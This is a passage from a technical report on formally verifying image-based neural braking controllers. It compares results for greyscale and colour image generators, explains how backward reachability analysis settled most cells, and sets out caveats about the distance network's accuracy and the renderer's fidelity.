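| Earlier greyscale generator | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Earlier greyscale generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New colour renderer | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The verifier had so far examined only three of the undecided cells in the last row. It found crashes in about 35 percent of the cells. This is less alarming than it looks, because no controller could stop in time from roughly 32 percent of the starting states, even with the strongest braking the model allows, about 7.9 m/s².

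Most of the new proofs came from working backwards from the unsafe states. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) describes this backward analysis as being as important as forward analysis. Akinwande and colleagues first worked out which states the car could be in partway through, then showed that none of them leads to a crash. This settled 3,774 cells. Unrolling several steps settled only three, and they have not found out why.

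The colour results also depend on using a simpler network to estimate distance. In ten GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells with this network but only 10 with the benchmark's original network, which uses attention. The simpler network is less accurate, with an average error of 0.38 metres compared with 0.17 for the original.

The guarantee also depends on how accurate the renderer is. Akinwande and colleagues compared generated images with driving-simulator frames not used in training, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. The new colour renderer scored 0.82, and the greyscale generator, for which they settled every cell, scored only 0.45. No theorem relates the generated images to those of a real camera.
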